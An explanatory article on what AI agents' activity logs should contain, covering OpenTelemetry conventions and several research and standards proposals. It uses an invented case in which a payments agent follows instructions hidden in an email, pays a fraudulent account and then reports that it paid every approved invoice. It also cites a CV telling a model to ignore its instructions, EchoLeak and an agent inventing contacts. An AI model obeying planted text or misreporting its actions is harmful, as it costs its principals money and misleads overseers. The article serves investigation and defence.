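# What an AI Agent's Activity Log Should Record

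## What is an agent's activity log, and what questions must it answer?

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools over several steps to pursue a goal. The tools are ordinary functions that, for example, search a mailbox, run a command or send a payment. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a row with nobody watching, so when something goes wrong, people have to work out afterwards what happened. Their main evidence is the agent's activity log, the stored record of its inputs, outputs and actions, along with contextual data such as times and software versions.

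Definitions of an activity log differ in scope. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs" and accepts that a log might hold only the more significant actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for all inputs and outputs of the model and every other component in the system. The papers share two authors, so the difference probably reflects a change of purpose. The earlier paper weighs several ways of overseeing agents against their harm to privacy, while the later one is about explaining accidents after they happen.

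### The agent loop

The software around the model is the scaffold (some engineers call it a harness). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Simplified, a run goes like this:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt, the text that goes to the model. In Codex the prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
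2. The model produces output. This is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call: a request, in structured form, that the scaffold run a named function with given arguments.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold runs the function and collects the result.
4. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model, which takes the run back to step 2.

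The model only produces text. Changes in the world, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted file, happen at step 3, and engineers call them side effects. The closing message is a poor guide to side effects because it is also model output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has edited on the user's machine, whatever its closing message says.

A complete log of an agent's run has to record each step as it happens. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, but the last prompt of a run may still be an incomplete record. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the earlier items with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item.

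### An invented case: the wrong account

Dana, an invented character, works in the finance office of a firm that runs a payments agent for its staff. One morning in March, she asks the agent to pay the approved supplier invoices. The agent can read the firm's invoice system, send payments through the firm's bank, and start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task and reports back. It starts one to search Dana's mailbox for emails about the invoices due.

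One email looks like a routine note from a supplier. It also contains white text on a white background, which Dana would never notice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that any assistant processing the message must use the new account. The sub-agent puts the new details in its summary. The main agent calls the payment tool with them, the bank accepts the payment, and £4,200 goes to an account the supplier has never owned. In its last message, the agent tells Dana that it has paid every approved invoice, but six weeks later the supplier asks for its money.

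The hidden text is a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions concealed in material an agent reads and then followed by the agent as if they came from the person it works for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This works because a model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, lets text typed into a web page run as a command. Programmers can fix it properly because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and he advises designers to limit what a system can do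 after an injection succeeds. If he is right, some injections will succeed even against well-built agents, and their owners will need a way to find out which ones succeeded.

### Traces, spans and attributes

Logging tools commonly store a run like Dana's as a trace, a structure that engineers use to follow one request through a large application. The usual terms come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for this kind of record. A span is the timed record of one operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, it has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and that of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent identifiers arrange them in a tree. The root span, which has no parent, covers the whole run.

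Attributes are named values attached to a span. In OpenTelemetry's example, a span tracks an operation that adds an item to a shopping cart, and its attributes could be the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. OpenTelemetry also publishes standard names for common attributes, so that different tools record the same thing in the same way.

In Dana's case, the root span would cover the run from her request to the closing message. Its child spans would be one for each call to the model, one for the sub-agent (with its own children for the emails it opened) and one for the payment, perhaps with the amount and destination account as attributes. None of these spans would show an error, so a search of the trace for failures would find nothing. The payment did finish, and OpenTelemetry's default status, "unset", means that an operation finished without an error.

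### Who can see what

Dana and her employer are the agent's principals, the people and organisations it acts for. The employer is also the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users. Another company, the model provider, serves the underlying model. The bank and the email service are tool providers.

The deployer can see the most. Chan and colleagues note that because it runs the system, it can in principle see every input and output, though it may choose not to store them. A tool provider sees only the calls to its own service. The bank, for example, receives an amount, a destination and the firm's credentials, but nothing about the email that led to the payment. Dana sees only her own request and the closing message, unless the deployer shows her more.

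In an agent built like Codex, each request to the model provider carries the conversation so far, so the provider receives the text of the malicious email once the scaffold has put it in a prompt. The provider also produces the arguments of the payment call, but the payment itself runs elsewhere, and the provider learns of it only through the result that the scaffold sends back. The provider also has some things that the deployer lacks. In Bolin's examples, Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted item that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The server also controls the system message, which ranks above every other instruction in the prompt.

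One advantage of these scattered records is that some come from outside the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a constructed teaching case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's own log carries valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments. The log of the mail gateway, the server that handles all the firm's external email, lists four from the agent's account. The signatures authenticate the entries in the agent's log but cannot reveal a missing one, so without the gateway's log nobody would have had a reason to look for a fourth email. Zhao does not conclude that the agent hid anything, since its log may have dropped an entry or a person may have used the same account.

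### Logging and monitoring

Real-time monitoring examines an agent's activity as it happens, so that software can flag or stop a bad action. Unlike logging, it can work without storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter on a messaging service, which may delete a harmful message at once whether or not the service logs the chat. They think monitoring suits violations of clear rules, because the software has to decide immediately. A rule that holds any payment to an account missing from the supplier list would have saved the £4,200, and applying it requires only the list and that one call. But if the firm has no such rule, monitoring without a log would leave Dana nothing to consult six weeks later.

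Some model providers already offer monitoring without storing customers' prompts and responses. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, while its safety systems check each interaction individually. Anthropic has comparable arrangements with some business customers, with exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Under these arrangements, it does not keep the text but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated checks for violations of its usage policy.

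Checking interactions one at a time misses patterns that appear only across many of them. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not sufficient, and it introduced 30-day retention starting with its Fable 5 model. OpenAI is instead testing Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls.

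So both companies accept that detection needs some context over time, but they disagree about who should hold it. Outsiders can't easily judge how well either approach catches misuse, because these are the companies' accounts of their own products. The dispute matters less to Dana, who depends on what her employer recorded. The model provider keeps its copy to detect misuse, and a copy deleted after 30 days is gone before the supplier complains.

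### Who reads the log

An agent's developers want to know why it fails so that they can fix it. Often the fault lies outside the model. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because the scaffold never showed it all the error messages in the terminal. To find such a fault, a developer needs the exact text that passed between the components. A sample of recent runs is usually enough, since a common fault will appear in it.

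A security team needs a record of every run, because the one it has to investigate may be the only one of its kind. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He singles out failed calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failures can reveal it early. The log also has to be quick to search and cover every user.

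Investigators come later and want to reconstruct a single event, so they need the complete record of one run and good reason to trust it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure without that record. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data with no action by the user, much as in Dana's case. After researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose it from public information but could offer only two possible explanations. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from genuine requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to determine which explanation is correct.

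People affected by an agent's actions rarely have any access to its log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such an interface would help Dana but not the supplier, who never used the agent. The supplier only needs to know where the money went and who authorised it, and can be told this without being allowed to read Dana's mailbox.

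These needs conflict. The full record that an investigator wants also contains much of Dana's correspondence, including messages from people who have never heard of the agent. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation requires it, and put only redacted or non-sensitive parts into incident reports. They would allow longer storage for agents that handle financial decisions or purchases, which would include a payments agent.

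### The questions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Trustworthiness applies to every entry in a log. In Dana's case, which has a wider set of readers, the other four break down into seven more specific questions.

- What did the agent do? An entry reading "payment sent" is close to useless here. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back, so that an auditor can tell that something happened and cannot reconstruct it. For Dana the missing detail would be the account number.
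- What changed? A tool call is a request. The bank could have refused the payment or held it for review, and a scaffold that retries after a timeout could pay twice.
- Who acted for whom? Dana instructed the main agent, the main agent instructed the sub-agent, and the money left under the firm's credentials.
- By what permission? Dana's firm had approved the invoices. Nobody had approved a new bank account. If Dana had clicked "confirm" in the chat window, there would be a further question of what that click authorised.
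- With which version? If the firm had changed the model or the scaffold the week before, the same email might have been harmless until then. An investigator who wants to re-run the case needs to know exactly which versions were in use.
- After reading what? Without the text of the email, the wrong account number looks like the model's own mistake, or even Dana's.
- Why? The model may have written out some reasoning before it made the call, and that text may mention the email. Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always match how the model actually reached its output.

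Omitting one of these can leave more than one question unanswered. Nian and colleagues prove that, among rules a program can check against a log, a rule is undecidable if the log never records a field it depends on, however many events the log contains. Suppose the firm's rule is to pay only accounts on the supplier list. If the log had thousands of entries for each run but no destination account, nobody could tell from it whether the agent broke that rule in March or had ever followed it.

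## What have researchers and standards bodies proposed that it contain?

Several groups have published lists of what an agent's log should contain, but no standard settles the question yet. The lists differ partly because some were written for users monitoring one agent, and others for accident investigators, engineers comparing thousands of runs, or auditors tracing who authorised an action.

### Early proposals

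OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) is mainly about what users should see, and suggests that deployers give users a ledger of their agent's actions. Reading a ledger afterwards slows the agent less than approving each action in advance, so a ledger can cover many more actions. OpenAI adds that actions left to later review should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. By that rule, Dana's firm should have required approval for a payment to a new account, since a bank transfer to a stranger is hard to reverse.

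OpenAI also suggests showing users everything the agent receives from tools and other agents, so that they can notice an outsider trying to manipulate it. Dana could then have seen the sub-agent's summary with the new bank details, and perhaps the hidden text itself. Users would also see the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Few people would read all of this, so OpenAI proposes that a second model read the log and flag problems. That could double the cost of running the agent's model, and a prompt injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor.

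Chan and colleagues also worried about harms that no single user would notice. One of their examples is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Any bias in its choices might show up only in data from many companies. The logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and investigators may have to link them to the logs of a successor that inherited its memory.

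They suggest separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning, self-critique and memory management. A log could also record how long the agent has been running and how much computing power it has used. Both the deployer and the tool provider could log a tool call. The deployer's log would show how the tool affected the agent, and the provider's would show more about the tool's own effects.

In this scheme, much of the information about identity is kept outside the log. Chan and colleagues would attach an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as its requests to a bank. The identifier could come with an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. How much is recorded would depend on the risk. For example, an agent that trades in financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader.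 They present these measures as options and do not argue for adopting them immediately.

### Working back from causes

Ezell and colleagues work more systematically, listing the possible causes of an incident and then asking what information would reveal each one. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions and company practices that made it likely. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

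- System factors are the same in every use of the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the scaffold and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). One such fault can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause it.
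- Contextual factors belong to a particular run: the task, the tools and the available information. A customer support agent might normally consult a customer's order history, and give only generic advice when the order system limits its requests.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. A coding agent that is adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

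An incident can involve all three causes. In Dana's case, a criminal put hidden text in an email, the scaffold passed it to the model, and the model treated it as an instruction. Each cause may need a different repair.

The information that investigators need also falls into three groups: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues match each item to the causes it can help identify. User prompts, outside material such as web pages, and all the information about tools, including their versions, errors and access requirements, can help identify contextual factors. Records from the scaffold's components and logs of changes to the system can help identify system factors. Only a few items are relevant to all three kinds of cause: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, metadata such as timestamps, and two items that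 mainly help investigators re-run an incident (the exact configuration and access to the model).

Ezell and colleagues' matching looks too strict in one place. They do not mark prompts or outside material as useful for identifying cognitive errors, but an investigator has to know that a coding agent received a piece of code before concluding that the agent overlooked it. The matching reflects their judgement, and they did not test it on real logs.

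Their distinction between what a company reports and what it only keeps applies to documentation and tools as well as logs. The report would give the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings such as the random seed, a number that helps reproduce a run. For each tool, it would give the name, version, available actions and access requirements. Investigators could then ask for the complete logs, the history of changes to the model and scaffold, and the details of each interaction with a tool. Those details include the calls the agent attempted, the errors it encountered, how it obtained access, and the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction. The state could be the contents of the cart for a shopping site, or the list of saved payees for Dana's payments tool.

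Some relevant information never passes through the agent. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Developers could ask users for such details, as many software companies already do when a program crashes.

### Reasoning as structured data

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, propose the Agent Execution Record, which stores an agent's reasoning in fixed fields that software can search. They argue that ordinary logs scatter this reasoning through free text. That makes it hard for a firm that runs hundreds of investigations a day through an agent to find out, for example, how often human experts disagree with the agent when it reports low confidence.

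Their example is an agent that investigates why users cannot connect to a database. Its record has five files:

- The envelope holds what triggered the run, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, who delegated the task, and the scope of the agent's permissions. It also lists the passages that the agent retrieved from reference documents.
- The plans file holds each version of the agent's plan and the step that led it to change course.
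- The steps file holds the tool calls with their inputs and outputs. Each step also has an intent (why the agent took it), an observation (what the agent concluded from the result) and an inference (what it would do next).
- The verdict holds the conclusion, the steps that support it and the explanations that the agent rejected.
- The metadata file holds items such as duration and cost.

In the example, the agent checks three machines for the program that accepts connections and finds it missing on the third. The observation is that the missing program explains the failed connections, and the inference is that the agent should examine the third machine. The agent eventually finds that this machine ran out of memory.

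Vispute and Kadam want these fields filled in during the run because agents can make identical tool calls for different reasons. One agent might check the connection program as part of a routine sweep, and another because it spotted an error code. The agent supplies its own reasons, however, and they may be wrong. Vispute and Kadam accept this and add independent checks of the agent's actions, but not of its reasons.

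A firm can also use the record to test a new model without touching any live system, by giving it the tool results from an old investigation and checking whether it reaches the same verdict.

### Authority and delegation

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents obtain and use permission to act. Their unit is the single tool call. For each one they would log:

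- the task or instruction behind the call
- the authorisation context, including the scope of the permission and how long it lasts
- the call's inputs, with sensitive fields redacted
- its outputs
- the delegation chain at that moment, meaning the sequence of grants by which authority passed from a person to the agent and on to any sub-agents
- the result of the permission check, including the rule that applied and whether anyone approved the call
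- links to the earlier steps and data that led to the call, which they expect to be the most expensive item to record

Surapani and colleagues call the first item "intent", but use the word differently from Vispute and Kadam. Surapani's scheme would record the intent of Dana's payment as "pay the approved supplier invoices", because that is what a person asked for. Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record might list it as "pay the supplier at its updated account". An auditor with both entries could see that the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

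Official standards work is at an earlier stage. Surapani and colleagues report that a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identifies gaps in agents' audit trails and calls for logs that the agents cannot tamper with.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published drafts on the subject, which are working documents and not standards. One of them, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes a system in which each participant keeps its own records and passes shared audit information along with its requests. An independent third party can also keep a log. In this system, Dana's firm and the bank would each have a record of the payment, and the shared information would help an auditor match the two records.

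Another draft, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, sets out a file format that chains records together with hashes, short fingerprints computed from data, so that anyone checking the log can detect an unauthorised change. Sharif maps the format to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers automatic record-keeping by high-risk systems. To keep personal data out of the log, the format stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. A hash could confirm that an email in Dana's mailbox is the one the agent read, but it could not recover the email's contents if she had deleted it.

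### Chains of agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend execution-chain logging when several agents contribute to one outcome. The log records each agent's actions, the messages it passes to other agents, its intermediate outputs, changes of state and relevant context. They also recommend that each running copy of an agent have its own identifier, linked to a named owner. If Dana's firm ran ten copies of the email-searching sub-agent, an investigator could use the identifiers to tell which one had read the false bank details.

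An incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents work alongside each other, shows why logging only messages is not enough. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named after it. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and they searched for it for four days. The error spread through a shared folder, so an investigator would need a record of who created the file and on what evidence.

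Better records help when entries are missing or when the decisive step is hard to find. But sometimes harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, and Reid and colleagues think investigators can then attribute it only to the agents as a group.

Reid and colleagues describe execution-chain logging as mandatory under AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, but the requirement is worded more loosely. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, which reproduces it, companies must log the system's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", and typical evidence of compliance is a screenshot of the logging code or settings. A screenshot can show that logging is on, but it is weak evidence that anyone could follow a task from one agent to the next.

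### How the proposals compare

The table shows six of the proposals. A dash means the proposal does not list the field in the log or its accompanying records.

| Proposal | Tool calls | Effects | Identities | Permissions | Versions | Inputs | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ledger of actions | – | – | – | – | Tool results, messages from other agents | Shown to the user |
| Chan and colleagues | Tool use and results | Tool provider's log | Identifier and agent card | Agent card | Agent card | Some inputs | Separate log |
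| Ezell and colleagues | Attempted and completed calls | Tool's state before, during and after | Anonymised user and session IDs | How the agent gained access | Model, system and tools | All inputs | Full trace |
| Vispute and Kadam | Inputs, outputs and timing | Tool outputs, with outside checks | Chain of authority | Scope and source of authority | Agent, model and prompt | Retrieved passages, tool outputs | Intent, observation and inference |
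| Surapani and colleagues | Redacted inputs, outputs | Tool outputs | Delegation chain | Scope, time limit and result of check | – | Task instruction, links to earlier data | – |
| Reid and colleagues | Each agent's actions | Changes of state | ID for each copy, named owner | – | – | Messages between agents, context | Intermediate outputs |

All six proposals cover the agent's actions and at least some of what it read. Five also include some form of reasoning. Surapani and colleagues leave it out, which fits their purpose, because whether a call was within someone's authority does not depend on the model's explanation for it.

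The proposals give the least attention to the effects of an agent's actions. Only Ezell and colleagues ask for the state of the tool before and after a call. An auditor relying on tool outputs would know that the bank accepted Dana's payment, but not whether the money arrived or was returned. Half of the lists also omit versions.

Nearly all of these proposals are based on arguments about what investigators would need. Ezell and colleagues work through one real case, EchoLeak, but had no log of it. Vispute and Kadam describe an evaluation they have not yet completed. In one part, they would score whether different kinds of record contain enough to answer questions about 20 incidents, such as why the agent took its third step and under whose authority.

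Software may also not record every field on a list. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an audit trail that should include each tool call's parameters, the request that triggered it and the chain of reasoning. But its sample code stores the time, the session, the function name, whether the call was starting or had failed, and details of any error. The code is only a sketch, but a log built that way would lack the account number in Dana's case.

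Reid and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a log is good enough. A firm would periodically take some completed tasks and ask reviewers to work out from the records what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. It would then measure how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, and which handoffs they missed. Repeating the exercise with a field removed would show how much that field helps, but none of these proposals includes such a result.

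## How does the common telemetry format describe an agent's run?

OpenTelemetry supplies standard attribute names and software, but it does not store the records. Code called instrumentation opens a span when an operation starts and closes it when the operation ends. Some libraries include instrumentation, and developers write the rest. OpenTelemetry's software then sends the finished spans to a backend, a product that stores them and lets engineers search them. They often pass through a collector first, which is a separate program that can filter or change them. The format is the same for every backend, so a firm can switch backends without rewriting its agent.

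The project's conventions for generative AI specify which spans an agent should produce and what to call their attributes. The conventions still have "Development" status, and the database company Greptime (2026) warns that attribute names and structures may change.

### The types of span

An agent's run normally appears as an `invoke_agent` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two versions of this span. An internal span describes an agent that runs in the same process as its caller, such as one built with the LangChain or CrewAI framework. A client span describes an agent that the caller reaches over a network, such as one hosted on AWS Bedrock. A client span shows that the caller invoked the agent and how long the invocation took. The remote agent's model and tool calls appear only if its host produces and shares spans for them.

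Some frameworks also group several agents into a workflow, which gets an `invoke_workflow` span above the agents' own spans. CrewAI has a separate concept for such a group, so it should report the workflow. Other frameworks treat the coordinator as one more agent, and under OpenTelemetry's conventions their instrumentation should omit the workflow span. Similar runs in two frameworks can therefore produce span trees of different shapes.

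Each call to a model gets its own span. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span's name joins the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4`. Its attributes include the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), the reason the model stopped, and settings such as the temperature. The span also names the provider, but the name can be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so the instrumentation may record `openai` when another company's model answered. The model names and the server's address can help identify the system.

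A retrieval span records a search of a document collection or similar source. It can list the documents returned, but the format calls for only an ID and a relevance score for each one. An investigator who wants the text has to find the document again, and it may have changed since the search.

A tool call gets an `execute_tool` span, such as `execute_tool send_payment`. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation to produce these spans wherever it can, and encourages developers to write their own for tools that automatic instrumentation does not cover. Dana's firm would probably have to do this, since its own developers likely wrote its payment tool. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, notes that agent spans in general appear only if the framework or some instrumentation emits them. A missing span leaves no visible gap, so if nobody had instrumented the payment tool, the trace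 would show one model call followed by another, with no payment between them.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The agent's software acts as a client and connects to an MCP server, a program that offers the tools. According to a feature request on GitHub, the conventions define one span for the client and another for the server, so both sides can record the same call. The span's name joins the MCP method and its target, as in `tools/call echo`, an example from the backend vendor Elastic. Elastic says its automatic instrumentation for Node.js captures network calls and database queries but does not capture MCP tool calls. GitHub's *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026), a change to the C# library for MCP, also labels these calls with the operation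 name `execute_tool`, so one search can find them alongside calls to tools that the scaffold runs itself.

Every type of span can carry `error.type`, which instrumentation must fill in if the operation failed, but a bug in the instrumentation can still hide the failure. A bug report on GitHub describes an MCP library that closed the client's span before checking whether the tool had returned an error, so a failed call did not show up as failed. A security team looking for an attacker's failed attempts would miss these calls.

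### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry gives each attribute one of four requirement levels, which tell the developers of instrumentation what to record:

- Required: always record it.
- Conditionally required: always record it when a stated condition holds, for example when the value is available.
- Recommended: record it by default if the value is easy to obtain. Developers can leave it out for a good reason, such as speed.
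- Opt-in: record it only if the user has switched it on.

A tool span has only one required attribute, the operation name. Spans for agents and model calls also require the provider. The table lists the attributes that matter most for accountability, with their requirement levels as of April 2026. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, the conventions now have their own repository, so some levels may have changed since then.

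| What it records | Attribute | Type of span | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ID | `gen_ai.agent.id` | Agent | Conditionally required, if applicable |
| Agent's name | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Agent | Conditionally required, when available |
| Agent's version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Agent | Conditionally required, when available |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Agent, model call | Conditionally required, when available |
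| Requested model | `gen_ai.request.model` | Agent, model call | Conditionally required, if available |
| Responding model | `gen_ai.response.model` | Model call | Recommended |
| System instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Agent, model call | Opt-in |
| Input messages | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Workflow, agent, model call | Opt-in |
| Output messages | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Workflow, agent, model call | Opt-in |
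| Tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Agent, model call | Opt-in |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool | Recommended |
| Tool call's ID | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Tool | Recommended, if available |
| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool | Opt-in |
| Tool result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool | Opt-in |
| Reasoning text | None of its own | Could appear only in output messages | Opt-in |

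Every attribute that could hold the wrong account number in Dana's case is opt-in, so a firm could follow the conventions exactly and still be unable to check payments against its supplier list. Nian and colleagues warn about this gap.

The agent's ID, name and version appear on agent spans but not on tool spans. To find out which agent sent a payment, an investigator has to follow the parent identifiers up from the tool span to the nearest agent span. If the span of the agent that sent it is missing, the search ends at the wrong agent or at none.

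The two model names can differ because developers often request a model by a general name. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the responding model is `gpt-4-0613`, a particular release. The responding model's name is more precise, but the requirement to record it is weaker. OpenTelemetry used to list the responding model on agent spans too, but the April text lists it only on model calls, probably because one run can use several models.

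A conversation ID connects separate traces. If Dana had asked the agent a follow-up question after lunch, it would have started a new trace with the same conversation ID. Instrumentation has to record the ID only when it is available, and an application that manages its own chat history may need to add it. Honeycomb, another backend vendor, requires the ID on every span in a conversation because its product groups spans by ID.

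Reasoning is the hardest item to place in the table. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, which can show that the model reasoned at length before it acted, but not what it wrote. No attribute on the model-call span is reserved for the reasoning text, so instrumentation would have to record the text with the output messages, and could do so only if the model provider had revealed it.

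### Why content capture is opt-in

OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user asks for them. The text is often large and expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and a firm may want different people to have access to operational data and to users' data. OpenTelemetry warns that message attributes are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and that system instructions, tool arguments and tool results may contain sensitive information. The second warning seems too weak for a payments agent, since the arguments of each payment will include someone's bank details.

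Application developers have three options:

1. They can record no content, which is the default.
2. They can record content as attributes on the spans. OpenTelemetry thinks this suits cases where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply, and gives testing before release as an example.
3. They can store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of telemetry.

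Content on spans grows quickly because many scaffolds resend the whole conversation with each model call. If each step adds about one unit of text, recording the full input to every call stores the first step's text n times, the second step's n − 1 times, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 units over n steps. A run of 20 steps would store 210 units to preserve 20 units of distinct text. Some messages may also exceed the size that a backend accepts.

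Instrumentation may let users filter or shorten messages. Shortening can mislead an investigation of prompt injection, since an attacker can put the hidden text at the end of a long email. The stored copy would then contain only the harmless part, and a reader might conclude that the email played no role in the payment.

With the third option, Dana's firm could let its engineers search spans for slow or failed calls without letting them read anyone's email. An investigator with the right permission could follow the reference from a span to the full text. OpenTelemetry describes a hook for this, a function that the firm supplies and the instrumentation calls with the instructions, the messages and the span. The hook can upload the text and add the reference to the span. It can also alter the messages, and if the firm records them on spans too, the instrumentation should record the altered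 version. So the firm could upload the complete email to restricted storage and then mask the account numbers in the copy that its engineers see.

OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write the reference. Until it does, a backend may display the reference as an ordinary string, and an outside investigator would need the firm's help to find the text.

### Linking spans from different programs

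Within a single process, OpenTelemetry's software keeps track of which span is open and makes it the parent of the next one. If Dana's main agent and sub-agent run in the same process, their spans are linked automatically. A sub-agent or tool on another machine doesn't have that information, called trace context, so the caller has to send it with the request.

For web requests, trace context usually travels in a header. MCP can also work between two programs on the same computer with no web request involved, so its trace context travels inside the message itself. A proposal from the Model Context Protocol project documents this practice, which the C# library and others had already adopted. The context goes in a field named `_meta`, under up to three keys. The most important is `traceparent`, and an example in the Model Context Protocol proposal gives it this value:

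`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate its four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace identifier.
- The next 16 characters identify the caller's span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's first span.
- `01` means that the caller has chosen to record this trace.

The other two keys are `tracestate`, which holds extra data for particular vendors, and `baggage`, a list of named values that the caller passes on. A firm could use baggage to give a tool server the conversation ID. Baggage also reaches servers that other companies run, so it is a poor place for a customer's name.

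The receiving server reads the trace identifier and uses it for its own spans. According to the documentation of a Go package on pkg.go.dev (2026), requests that cross between client and server then "chain into a single trace". If both sides send their spans to the same backend, an engineer sees them as one tree. A bank would keep its spans to itself, but if it stored the trace identifier, the firm could quote it and the bank could find the matching payment. The identifier only helps to match records and does not prove who made the request, because any caller can send any value.

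The link can also fail without anyone noticing. If the agent framework Strands Agents hits an error while adding the trace context to a tool call, it logs the error and makes the call without the context, so that telemetry never causes a tool call to fail. That is sensible for Dana, who wants her invoices paid, but the server would receive no trace identifier and would start a new trace. An investigator would then find two unconnected records and have to match them by time.

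### The wrong payment as a span tree

Suppose Dana's firm follows the conventions, has switched on content capture, and reaches its mail through an MCP server that it runs itself. The tree below shows her run, with invented values. It leaves out repeated attributes and most of the emails. Attributes marked "opt-in" would be missing by default.

```
trace ID 7c1e...a904, shared by every span

invoke_agent payments-agent
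│    gen_ai.agent.id = agent_payments
│    gen_ai.agent.version = 3.2.0
│    gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_8812
│
├─ chat example-model
│    gen_ai.request.model = example-model
│    gen_ai.response.model = example-model-0115
│
├─ execute_tool list_approved_invoices
├─ chat example-model
│
├─ execute_tool start_mail_search
│  └─ invoke_agent mail-search-agent
│     │    gen_ai.agent.id = agent_mail_search
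│     ├─ chat example-model
│     ├─ tools/call read_email          (client span)
│     │  │    mcp.method.name = tools/call
│     │  │    gen_ai.tool.call.result =
│     │  │      email with the hidden text          opt-in
│     │  └─ tools/call read_email       (server span)
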